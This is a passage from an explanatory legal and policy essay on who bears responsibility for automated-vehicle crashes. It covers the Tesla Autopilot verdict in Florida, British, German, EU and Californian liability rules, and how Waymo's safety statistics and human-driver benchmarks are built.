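In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose compensating injured people without requiring proof of fault or a defect. Their scheme, "manufacturer enterprise responsibility", would cover cars that need no human driver and would begin once these make up about a quarter of registered vehicles. An injured person would claim from a fund that manufacturers pay into, and would have to show only that the injury arose from the operation of such a car. In exchange, they would lose the right to sue over the injury. Abraham and Rabin reason that once people stop driving, manufacturers are in the best position to prevent crashes, so there is little point in arguing about the cause of each one.

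The main objection to strict liability is that manufacturers would pay for crashes they could not have prevented, such as when somebody runs out from behind a parked van. This may be acceptable in exchange for certainty about who pays, since manufacturers can spread the cost over every car they sell. The effect on other parties is harder to justify, because the manufacturer would also pay when a road contractor failed to put out cones or a fleet operator skipped repairs. If the manufacturer could recover some of the money from them, the companies would argue about fault again. Legislators can also name a payer without creating a fund, as Britain has done with insurers.

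### The crash on Card Sound Road

Abraham and Rabin's scheme would not have applied to the case that produced the best-known verdict about automated driving, because the car needed a driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance. The cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph.

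McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with serious injuries. McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later agreed that he would otherwise have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

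The plaintiffs sued McGee separately and settled with him, Fortune (2025) reports. In their suit against Tesla, Judge Beth Bloom threw out the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before trial but let them argue design defect and failure to warn. Tesla had already won a trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. The McGee crash led to the first such case with a victim outside the car, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out, so Tesla could not defend itself by blaming the person suing.

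The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had three design defects. The table sets their evidence beside the replies that Tesla (2025) gave in court.

| Alleged defect | Plaintiffs' evidence | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads | Tesla's manual said its steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads. Cadillac's rival system already refused to work elsewhere. | Industry guidance left the driver to decide where to use such a system. |
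| It did too little to keep the driver attentive | In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention. He could restore it by parking briefly. | The car checked for hands on the wheel, and no manufacturer has to prevent every misuse. |
| It did not brake or sound an alert | The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian. | The braking system was for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and no car sold in 2019 would have stopped. |

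The evidence about monitoring seems the most damaging. On the final drive alone, McGee received five audible warnings and one lockout, and he was one chime away from a second lockout. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the system. The argument about braking is weaker. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard showed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he held down the accelerator. The plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed by itself.

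The plaintiffs could also point to much of Tesla's marketing. A Tesla video stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem", and two days before the crash he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

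It is less clear how much of this reached McGee. Nobody showed that he had seen the video or heard Musk's statements, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. He had probably watched other videos, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel. He testified that he knew the car would not stop for signs, but thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to avoid a parked car. If so, he knew that driving was his job but was wrong about what would happen if he stopped doing it.

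Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn about the danger of driving without looking, because that danger was obvious. Bloom replied that the jury had to decide instead whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Tesla's own statements suggested that it was not obvious.

### Tesla's bill

On 1 August 2025, after about seven hours of deliberation, the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury valued the loss to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, for a total of $129 million, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*. Tesla's 33% share was $42.57 million, of which $19.47 million was for the parents and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, so the company owed $242.57 million. Law360 reported a verdict of $329 million, which is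 the total before the division of fault. The other $86.43 million was McGee's share, which the plaintiffs could not collect from him under this verdict because he had already settled.

Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding and had overridden the cruise control, and even the plaintiffs' side accepted that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the collision. But these facts cover only the moments before the crash. Tesla could have acted during the previous three months, when McGee was repeatedly ignoring its warnings. Official crash statistics are also biased towards the last failure before a crash.

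Florida law allows several causes as long as each was substantial, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove that Tesla was the only cause, or even the main one. Tesla's better argument on causation was that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. The plaintiffs' experts conceded this, and Cummings had no study showing that Autopilot users look away more often to pick up dropped objects. The jury therefore had to infer that Autopilot had made McGee more careless. His history of lockouts and his belief in a "copilot" make that plausible, though not certain.

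Tesla also complained that the jury had heard prejudicial evidence about Musk, other accidents and missing crash data. The complaint about the data now looks weaker. In October 2025 Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

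On 20 February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict. She found that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds liability, they want it to remove the punitive damages or cut them to three times the compensatory damages Tesla owes.

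| Possible result | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court upholds the whole judgment | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Court limits punitive damages to three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Court limits them to the size of Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| Court removes them | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
| Court rules that Tesla is not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

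The dispute over the limit on punitive damages is partly about whether to calculate it from Tesla's share of the compensation or from the full $129 million. The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share but only about 1.6 times the full amount.

Several business groups support Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that punitive damages are hard to reconcile with a trial that dealt only with strict product liability, in which jurors do not have to find anyone at fault. The concern is reasonable, but the judge gave this jury separate instructions on punitive damages, which required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The foundation would also rule out punitive damages whenever someone else was mainly to blame. Under that rule, a company could avoid punishment for knowingly encouraging drivers to look away if a driver who did so was mainly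 to blame for the crash.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system was state of the art and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. That decision is probably Tesla's best argument against the $200 million, since federal judges applying Florida law usually follow the state's appeals courts.

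The brief also argues that Tesla could have reduced its risk of liability by offering no driver assistance, so verdicts like this will discourage safety features. The argument has some force for braking, because a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, as Uber's engineers also feared. It is weaker for the other two defects, because Tesla could have kept Autopilot but stopped it from working on Card Sound Road, or made it harder for drivers to get round a lockout.

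The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla refused an offer to settle the Benavides case for $60 million before the trial, about a quarter of what it now owes. It has continued to settle other cases. In September 2026 it reached a confidential settlement over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire engine on a California freeway in 2023 with Autopilot on. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the judge had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and cleared the way for a jury trial. Because of the settlement, no jury will decide whether the name helped to cause that crash.

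### What a percentage leaves out

The 67/33 split let the jury hold McGee mainly responsible without excusing Tesla, and it gave the judge a percentage to apply to the $129 million. But it is a poor account of how the crash happened. If the plaintiffs were right, the crash required both a driver who looked away and a car that made looking away easy on an unsuitable road, so removing either would have prevented it. By that measure, each party's share would be 100%. Because jurors have to make the shares add up to 100%, the split can only express a judgement about how much responsibility each party should bear.

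Dividing fault by percentage also treats the two contributions as separate, but the plaintiffs argued that Tesla's conduct had helped cause McGee's mistake. Suppose the jurors thought that a third of McGee's share came from trust in Autopilot that Tesla had encouraged. They could reasonably assign those 22 percentage points to McGee, who made the mistake, or to Tesla, which had made it more likely. Assigning them to Tesla would raise its share to about 55% and its compensatory damages from $42.57 million to about $71 million, with no change in the jurors' view of the facts.

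The jury assigned no share of the fault to anyone else. Most of Card Sound Road had no lighting, and drivers without Autopilot have also run the stop sign at that junction. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but according to Tesla, NHTSA rejected that advice. A Florida jury can assign a percentage of fault to someone who is not a defendant, as this one did with McGee, but normally only if a defendant asks for it and proves that person's fault. Although Tesla had good reason to name McGee, it had very little reason to name NHTSA, its own regulator.

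An engineer also cannot tell from the 33% figure whether to restrict the roads where the system can be used, improve the monitoring or rewrite the warnings. Nor does the figure show who owes most of the damages. Tesla bears a third of the responsibility but owes about 74% of the $329 million, because the punitive damages fell on it alone.

Hanson Bridgett points out that a truly driverless vehicle has no human driver to bear two-thirds of the fault. A jury would have to divide that share among the developer, the fleet operator and any other defendants, or assign it all to one company.

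## Naming the responsible party in advance

A law that names, before any crash, who is responsible for the driving can spare juries much of the work of dividing fault. It has to treat compensation, punishment and immunity separately, because the party best able to pay a victim quickly may have done nothing wrong. The law can do harm if it names someone with little control over the car.

### A company behind every British car

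The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. Tesla's Autopilot could not have met this test, because McGee was supposed to be watching the road. Each authorisation covers particular places and conditions, much like an operating domain.

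Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity" with general responsibility for making sure the car keeps meeting this standard. The entity will usually be the car maker or the software developer. It must be competent, of good repute and financially sound, and a public register records its name. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, explains that the entity needs enough money for software updates throughout the car's life and any penalties. This arrangement is close to Champagne and Tonkens's blank cheque, except that the party accepting responsibility is likely to be a company and can change the machine.

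A car that travels with nobody ready to take over also needs a licensed operator, who must detect and respond to problems during the journey, such as a breakdown or a passenger falling ill. A company like Waymo could hold both positions.

When an authorised car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the government can order the entity to change its practices, compensate road users or pay a penalty. It can also suspend the authorisation. A narrow exception spares the entity the orders and penalties if the operator's breach of its licensing rules "wholly caused" the offence. If a British operator's remote worker gave the same wrong answer about a school bus as the worker in Michigan, the entity would struggle to show that the operator was the whole cause, because the car would still have driven past an extended stop arm visible to its cameras.

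Companies and their staff face the heaviest penalties for giving the government false safety information or withholding information that the rules require, which can bring up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have shown a higher risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. In the invented case of the road worker's broken leg, the manager who hid the test results could face this charge if the rules had required the company to hand them over and the injury was serious enough. This offence would have made little difference in Arizona in 2018, because the state had asked Uber for almost no information that it could have falsified.

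### Where the user's immunity ends

Some authorised cars will need a "user-in-charge", a person in the driver's seat who can take over. While the self-driving feature is on, this person is not guilty of offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or careless driving. The user must still be sober, licensed and awake, and must not use a hand-held phone, but may look away from the road and use the car's built-in screen. The law therefore does not require people to supervise automation for hours, which they do badly.

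The user remains responsible for unpaid tolls, and for where the car is parked if they leave it. They lose the immunity if they tamper with the car so that the feature works outside its authorised conditions. The UK Parliament also made it an offence to switch the feature on when it would be obvious to a competent and careful user that the car's condition made this dangerous. If somebody dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

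The hardest limit to apply concerns handovers. A car can issue a "transition demand", which gives the user a set period to take control. The car must keep driving safely during that period, and the user remains immune until it ends. The Act does not specify how long the period must be. UN Regulation 157, an international standard for automated lane keeping, requires at least 10 seconds, and the Department for Transport has asked whether Britain should set its own minimum. In the experiment by Beckers and colleagues, most participants blamed Robyn, a driver whose car demanded an immediate takeover, but Robyn would probably have been immune under this law.

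A user who ignores a proper demand loses the immunity when the time to respond runs out. But the car must deal safely with a user who does not respond, and the user keeps the immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to do so. A crash shortly after an ignored demand will often mean that the car failed to deal safely with the user's inaction. The user is more likely to lose the immunity if the car stops as designed and blocks a lane.

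In court, users must prove that they were in charge and that the transition period had not ended. But they need only produce enough evidence that the car failed to deal safely with their failure to respond, which prosecutors must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt. Most of these cases will probably depend on the car's records.

### The insurer pays first

Under UK Parliament's *Automated vehicles* (2022), the amended first part of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. This applies even if the car only partly caused the accident. The person in the driver's seat can claim too, whereas ordinary compulsory insurance covers only what that person owes to others.

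The insurer can pay less if the victim's own conduct contributed to the harm. It can also refuse to cover policyholders who knowingly skipped a safety-critical software update, but it must still pay an injured pedestrian and then try to recover the money from the policyholder.

After paying, the insurer can claim from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer, another driver or a careless road contractor. This avoids a weakness of Abraham and Rabin's proposed manufacturers' fund, which would charge car makers for other people's mistakes. Companies still argue about fault, but they do so after the victim has the money.

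The weakness of the British arrangement is that an insurer claiming against a manufacturer usually still has to prove negligence or a defect under ordinary law. If expert witnesses cost more than the claim is worth, the insurer may absorb the loss and raise premiums, and the company that wrote the software pays nothing. But an insurer with hundreds of similar claims is better placed than one injured person, because it can pay for the expert analysis once and reuse it.

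### What has taken effect in Britain

The immunity does not protect anybody yet. The government cannot authorise a car until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. The government published its draft in June in *Automated vehicles* (2026). CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the consultation closed on 9 September and that full implementation should follow in the second half of 2027.

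A separate permit for automated passenger services, available since 15 May 2026, allows trials without a safety driver. By early September no operator in London had completed the first stage of the process, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). The national government grants the permit, but Transport for London must consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommends giving the city full power over the permit, and notes that Transport for London had not given a date for publishing its guidance on consent.

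Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September under the older rules for private hire cars. Those rules require a licensed driver who stays ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout the trip. Popa cites a passenger who described the driver's hands hovering over the steering wheel. Uber required the same posture of Vasquez in Tempe. London's rules make the driver responsible in advance, but the driver controls neither the software nor the design of the job.

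From 7 January 2027, British regulations will also limit the marketing of driver assistance as if it were self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). A similar rule in Florida might have left the plaintiffs in the Tesla case with much less marketing to show the jury.

### Germany's keeper and technical supervisor

German law makes a vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it at its own expense and decides how to use it, responsible for compensating victims. Under the Road Traffic Act, the keeper is liable for injuries caused by the vehicle's operation, even without proof of fault, unless the cause was something like a natural disaster. This rule is much older than automation, so German lawmakers did not have to make a new party liable. For harm caused by automated driving, they doubled the cap on the keeper's strict liability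 for deaths and injuries from €5 million to €10 million per accident. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

The driver is liable too, unless they can show they were not at fault. Amendments from 2017 allow the driver of a highly automated car to look away from the road, but they must stay alert enough to take over "without undue delay" when the system signals them to, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving. This standard is more flexible than a fixed number of seconds, but it makes it harder for drivers to know in advance how quickly they must respond.

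In 2021 Germany added rules for driverless cars. The cars may operate only in areas the authorities have approved, and each needs a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the car off and approve a manoeuvre when it is stuck. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously. The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor approves and refuse it if it would endanger people. With such a check, the car in Austin might have stayed behind the school bus despite the wrong answer it received from Michigan.

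A named human supervisor could easily become a moral crumple zone. German law reduces this risk by making the vehicle's keeper liable regardless of fault and requiring the keeper to insure the supervisor. A claimant who sues the supervisor personally must also prove fault, whereas an ordinary driver is presumed to be at fault unless they show otherwise.

### Product liability in the European Union

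The keeper's insurer will want to recover what it paid out from the manufacturer, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive should make that easier. The 1985 directive still covers cars that reach the market by 9 December 2026, although a software update that substantially modifies a car may bring it under the new rules.

Under the directive, a manufacturer remains liable for defects that appear after the sale if they come from updates it controls or from its failure to supply a safety update. Courts can order companies to disclose relevant evidence. They can presume a defect if a company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, and in some technically complex cases.

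A manufacturer owes the victim no less because someone else's mistake contributed to the crash. If missing cones and bad software together cause a crash, the victim can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which then has to pursue the road contractor. Under Florida's system of separate shares, the victim would have to collect from each of them.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over negligence. It would have given them access to evidence and let courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A claimant who blames a fleet operator's carelessness rather than a defective car therefore still depends on national rules.

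### California sends the notice to the company

California names the manufacturer as the party that deals with the state but leaves compensation to the courts. Since 1 July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to issue its manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance", a change that KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reported in advance. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the driving could have injured somebody.

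This procedure relies heavily on the company's honesty. The California State Assembly notes that police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, and that it is unclear how they could check whether the company has passed it on. A single notice carries no specified penalty, but KTVU reports that a company can lose its permit for repeated or severe violations. A simple improvement would be for police to send the notice to both the company and the DMV.

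The April rules are stronger in emergencies. If a company's cars enter or stay in a zone that officials have ordered them to avoid, the state can restrict or suspend the company's permit, according to the California DMV. The new power to limit fleets also lets the state respond to a particular weakness, as it did when it took Waymo off freeways in November.

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to prove that they can pay court judgments, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. State law sets the amount at $5 million. This helps only victims who win in court. Each car must also record sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years.

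Before using a self-driving feature for the first time, a private buyer in California must accept an agreement certifying that they are "fully aware" of what the feature can and cannot do. A manufacturer could show this agreement to a jury after a crash. Like Robyn's manual, the agreement deserves little weight if the buyer did not know how hard a sudden takeover is.

### Whether Congress would override the states

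In the United States, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built and perform, while states handle licensing, insurance, traffic rules and most lawsuits. A state cannot set its own standard for an aspect of performance that a federal safety standard already covers. Because no general federal standard covers driving software, California has had room to write its rules.

Bills in Congress would limit states' freedom to set their own rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, which passed the House in 2017 but never passed the Senate, would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated driving systems. States would have kept control of registration, insurance and traffic law, and people could still have brought ordinary injury claims. A new SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in early 2026, would require developers to keep a safety case, a documented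 argument that their cars are safe. Like the 2017 bill, it would override state rules on how the systems perform. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, introduced in 2025, would create national rules for driverless trucks and override conflicting state rules.

The effect on California would depend on how courts read "performance". The notices of noncompliance would probably survive, since they enforce ordinary traffic law. The state's safety-case requirement would be the least likely to survive. Fleet limits fall in between, because an order to keep cars off freeways looks like traffic regulation but depends on a judgement about the software. If Congress had already removed the power to impose such limits without giving NHTSA an equally quick one, no regulator might have been able to order Waymo off freeways as promptly as California did.

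### One handover crash under three laws

Suppose a privately owned Level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway at 60 mph, on a road its authorisation covers. The owner is reading the news on the built-in screen. A lorry has broken down ahead, and its driver is standing behind it with a warning triangle. The software detects the danger late and alerts the owner to take over four seconds before impact. She grabs the wheel with one second left, but the car hits the lorry driver. His losses come to 400,000 in the local currency, and her injuries cost 50,000.

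Driving software can shut down even closer to a crash than this. According to the California State Assembly, a small rounding error shut down the driving system of a driverless test car from the developer Pony.ai in California in October 2021, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

| | Britain, with the Act fully in force | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the lorry driver? | The car's insurer, without proof of fault or defect | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault or defect | The owner if careless, or the manufacturer if he proves negligence or a defect |
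| Who pays the owner? | The car's insurer | The manufacturer, if she proves a defect | The manufacturer, if she proves negligence or a defect |
| Who can the state penalise? | The self-driving entity | The owner, if careless | The manufacturer, through its permit; the owner, if careless |
| Who is immune? | The owner, for how the car drove | Nobody, though the owner can show she was not at fault | Nobody |

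The lorry driver is clearly better off in Britain or Germany. In California he has a good product liability claim, because the car covered about 107 metres in those four seconds and could have stopped in about half that distance by braking hard. But he has to pay experts to show this. If the jury assigned the owner 25% of the fault, she would owe $100,000, but California's minimum insurance policy covers only $30,000 per injured person. The manufacturer might have to pay the rest of his medical bills and lost wages, but not her share of the damages for pain.

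The owner does best in Britain. Her insurer pays for her injuries, and she is immune as long as she did not drive carelessly in the last second, because four seconds is far too short for a lawful transition period. In Germany, the keeper's strict liability does not cover a person who was operating the vehicle, and as the keeper she can hardly claim against herself. She could probably show, though, that she responded without undue delay.

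Suppose the car had sounded the alarm 15 seconds before impact, with a 10-second transition period, and she had kept reading. The insurers in Britain and Germany would still pay the lorry driver, but a German prosecutor could charge her with negligently injuring him, and a Californian jury would probably raise her share of the fault. In Britain she would lose her immunity after 10 seconds but might well regain it. This is because a car that drives into somebody has not dealt safely with her failure to respond. Her insurer could still reduce her compensation.

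The car needs to be able to stop safely when a user doesn't respond to an alarm, because the user might have fainted. Keeping pressure on the company to build that ability seems worth letting a few careless users avoid conviction, though the British result may seem too lenient toward someone who ignored a loud alarm, since looking up is easy.

### Parties outside the statutes

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, only self-driving entities and licensed operators are "regulated bodies", which can receive compliance orders and penalties. The government can require road authorities to report incidents, but the Act creates no sanctions for a council that fails to put out traffic cones. The insurer can still try to recover its payout from the council under ordinary law. The Act's penalties are heavier for people who deliberately create a danger on the road. In England and Wales, they can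 face 14 years in prison if the danger makes a self-driving car break a traffic rule and kill or seriously injure someone.

These laws also largely leave out regulators. The British government must monitor authorised cars and publish its conclusions every year, but it faces no penalty under the Act for authorising an unsafe one.

Responsibility is harder to assign when contractors provide remote support. The Department for Transport expects some British operators to hire other firms for remote operations, and *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* states that the operator will keep the ultimate legal responsibility. That prevents an operator from escaping its duties by outsourcing them, but it also means that the government cannot fine the contractor directly. Individual workers have less protection than the contractor, because the government can summon people who do paid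 work for an operator, even abroad, and a person it names commits an offence by refusing to attend without a good excuse. Prosecutors generally cannot use the person's answers against them, which should make it easier to admit a mistake.

These people's working conditions also matter. The Department for Transport has asked how many cars one assistant should support and for how long, but the Act sets no limits on either. The California State Assembly points out that remote drivers of heavy trucks in the state may drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, while the rules set no maximum for remote drivers of robotaxis. A taxi driver there must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving.

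## What "safer than a human driver" means and how it is measured

Britain's safety principles for self-driving cars must aim to make them at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in its cities, including drunk drivers. Either comparison could support the claim that a car is safer than a human driver, but a car could easily beat Waymo's benchmark without meeting Britain's standard.

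### Five thresholds

A car is safer than the average driver if it crashes less often per mile than all human drivers taken together, including those who are drunk, texting or half asleep. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) distinguish between comparing a car with this average and comparing it with how well a human could drive, and they consider both comparisons legitimate. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund.

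A sober driver who is watching the road sets a higher standard. Waymo's engineers use a model of such a driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), when they test how well their software avoids collisions.

Britain's "careful and competent driver" is an even more demanding benchmark than a sober, attentive driver, because a sober person watching the road may still drive too fast or misjudge a gap. The wording comes from the offence of careless driving, for which courts consider how somebody drove on one occasion, not how often they crash. The benchmark can therefore be used to judge conduct as well as crash rates.

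Positive risk balance is the requirement that automated driving cause less harm overall than human driving. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed it in 2017 as a condition for licensing self-driving cars. It resembles the average-driver threshold but concerns total harm, so the severity of injuries and the amount of driving also count.

Finally, one can require that the cars cause no new kinds of harm. A faulty update or a hacker could affect thousands of cars at once, which no human driver's mistake can do.

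A self-driving car can meet one of these thresholds and miss another. Suppose researchers in an invented city knew exactly how many people each kind of driver injures per 100 million miles.

| Who is injured | Average driver | Sober, attentive driver | Careful and competent driver | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 80 | 48 | 36 | 27 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 20 | 12 | 9 | 22 |
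| Anyone, through a faulty update to the whole fleet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 45 | 50 |

With 50 injuries, the car is safer than the average driver and the sober, attentive one, but not the careful and competent one. Its risk balance is positive if every injury counts equally, and would stay positive unless each injury to a pedestrian or cyclist counted for more than 26 injuries to people in cars. But if cheap rides led people to travel more than twice as far, total injuries would exceed 100 and the balance would turn negative. The car also breaks the ban on new kinds of harm, and it injures slightly more pedestrians and cyclists than the average driver does.

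The ban on new kinds of harm is too strict if taken literally. Airbags have killed people who would have survived without them, yet few people would give them up. The ban makes more sense as a reason to investigate a new kind of harm separately, even when the overall safety record looks good.

### Why 275 million miles

Nobody has such complete figures for real cars, and deaths are the hardest harm to measure because they are so rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation has four steps.

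1. Suppose the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers. The chance of a death in any one mile is then 0.0000000109, and the chance of no death is 0.9999999891.
2. The chance of driving n miles without a death is 0.9999999891 multiplied by itself n times, or 0.9999999891ⁿ.
3. For 95% confidence, n must be so large that cars this deadly would have a clean record only 5% of the time. That means 0.9999999891ⁿ = 0.05.
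4. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999999891), which is about 275 million.

Human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, and an equally deadly self-driving fleet would have none about one time in twenty.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and that distance is enough only if no one is killed. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) accepts that it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road.

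The calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini states this assumption in a mailing-list message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The assumption does not hold for a robotaxi fleet, which gets new software and moves into new cities. A mile driven in Phoenix in 2021 is weak evidence about the safety of a car running current software in Atlanta.

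### Waymo's figures

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a company with a large fleet can measure how often they happen. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

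| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Estimated crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 357 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 841 |

The first row is based on very few crashes. The percentages imply that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes, while human drivers would have had 58. For crashes with any injury, the numbers are about 183 and 1,024.

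Rates are more useful than counts when a fleet is growing. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the company's rate per mile fell. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cautions that the validity of a per-mile comparison also depends on geography, operating conditions and how researchers construct the benchmark.

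### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo's researchers describe their method in journal papers, including Scanlon and colleagues (2024) and Kusano and colleagues (2025). They start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the company operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They then make three choices that affect the result.

A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the comparable rate for human drivers is crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look much more dangerous than it is.

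They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common in dense areas, where robotaxis spend much of their time. They raise the injury figure for human drivers to account for crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of injury crashes. They do not make this correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

The human benchmark varies between cities much more than Waymo's crash rate does. Waymo's cars have 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, depending on the city, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco is therefore due in large part to the very high benchmark there.

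Teoh and colleagues checked Waymo's results with a different method. They took the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and removed duplicates, crashes on private property and cases where a human was driving. Then they read each description and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. The crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

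The study was much less favourable to Waymo in San Francisco, where the company's overall crash rate was only 35% lower than that of human drivers. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The study's human benchmark for San Francisco was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used a wider area that includes Oakland, did not weight it towards the streets Waymo drives on and did not correct for unreported crashes.

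The choice of benchmark considerably changes the size of the reduction, but Waymo's injury crash rate is still 55% lower than the human rate when the least favourable figures from both sources are combined. Waymo's full count is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the uncorrected human rate across the four areas in the IIHS study is 1.49. The years and cities do not match exactly, and the comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police.

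### Deaths

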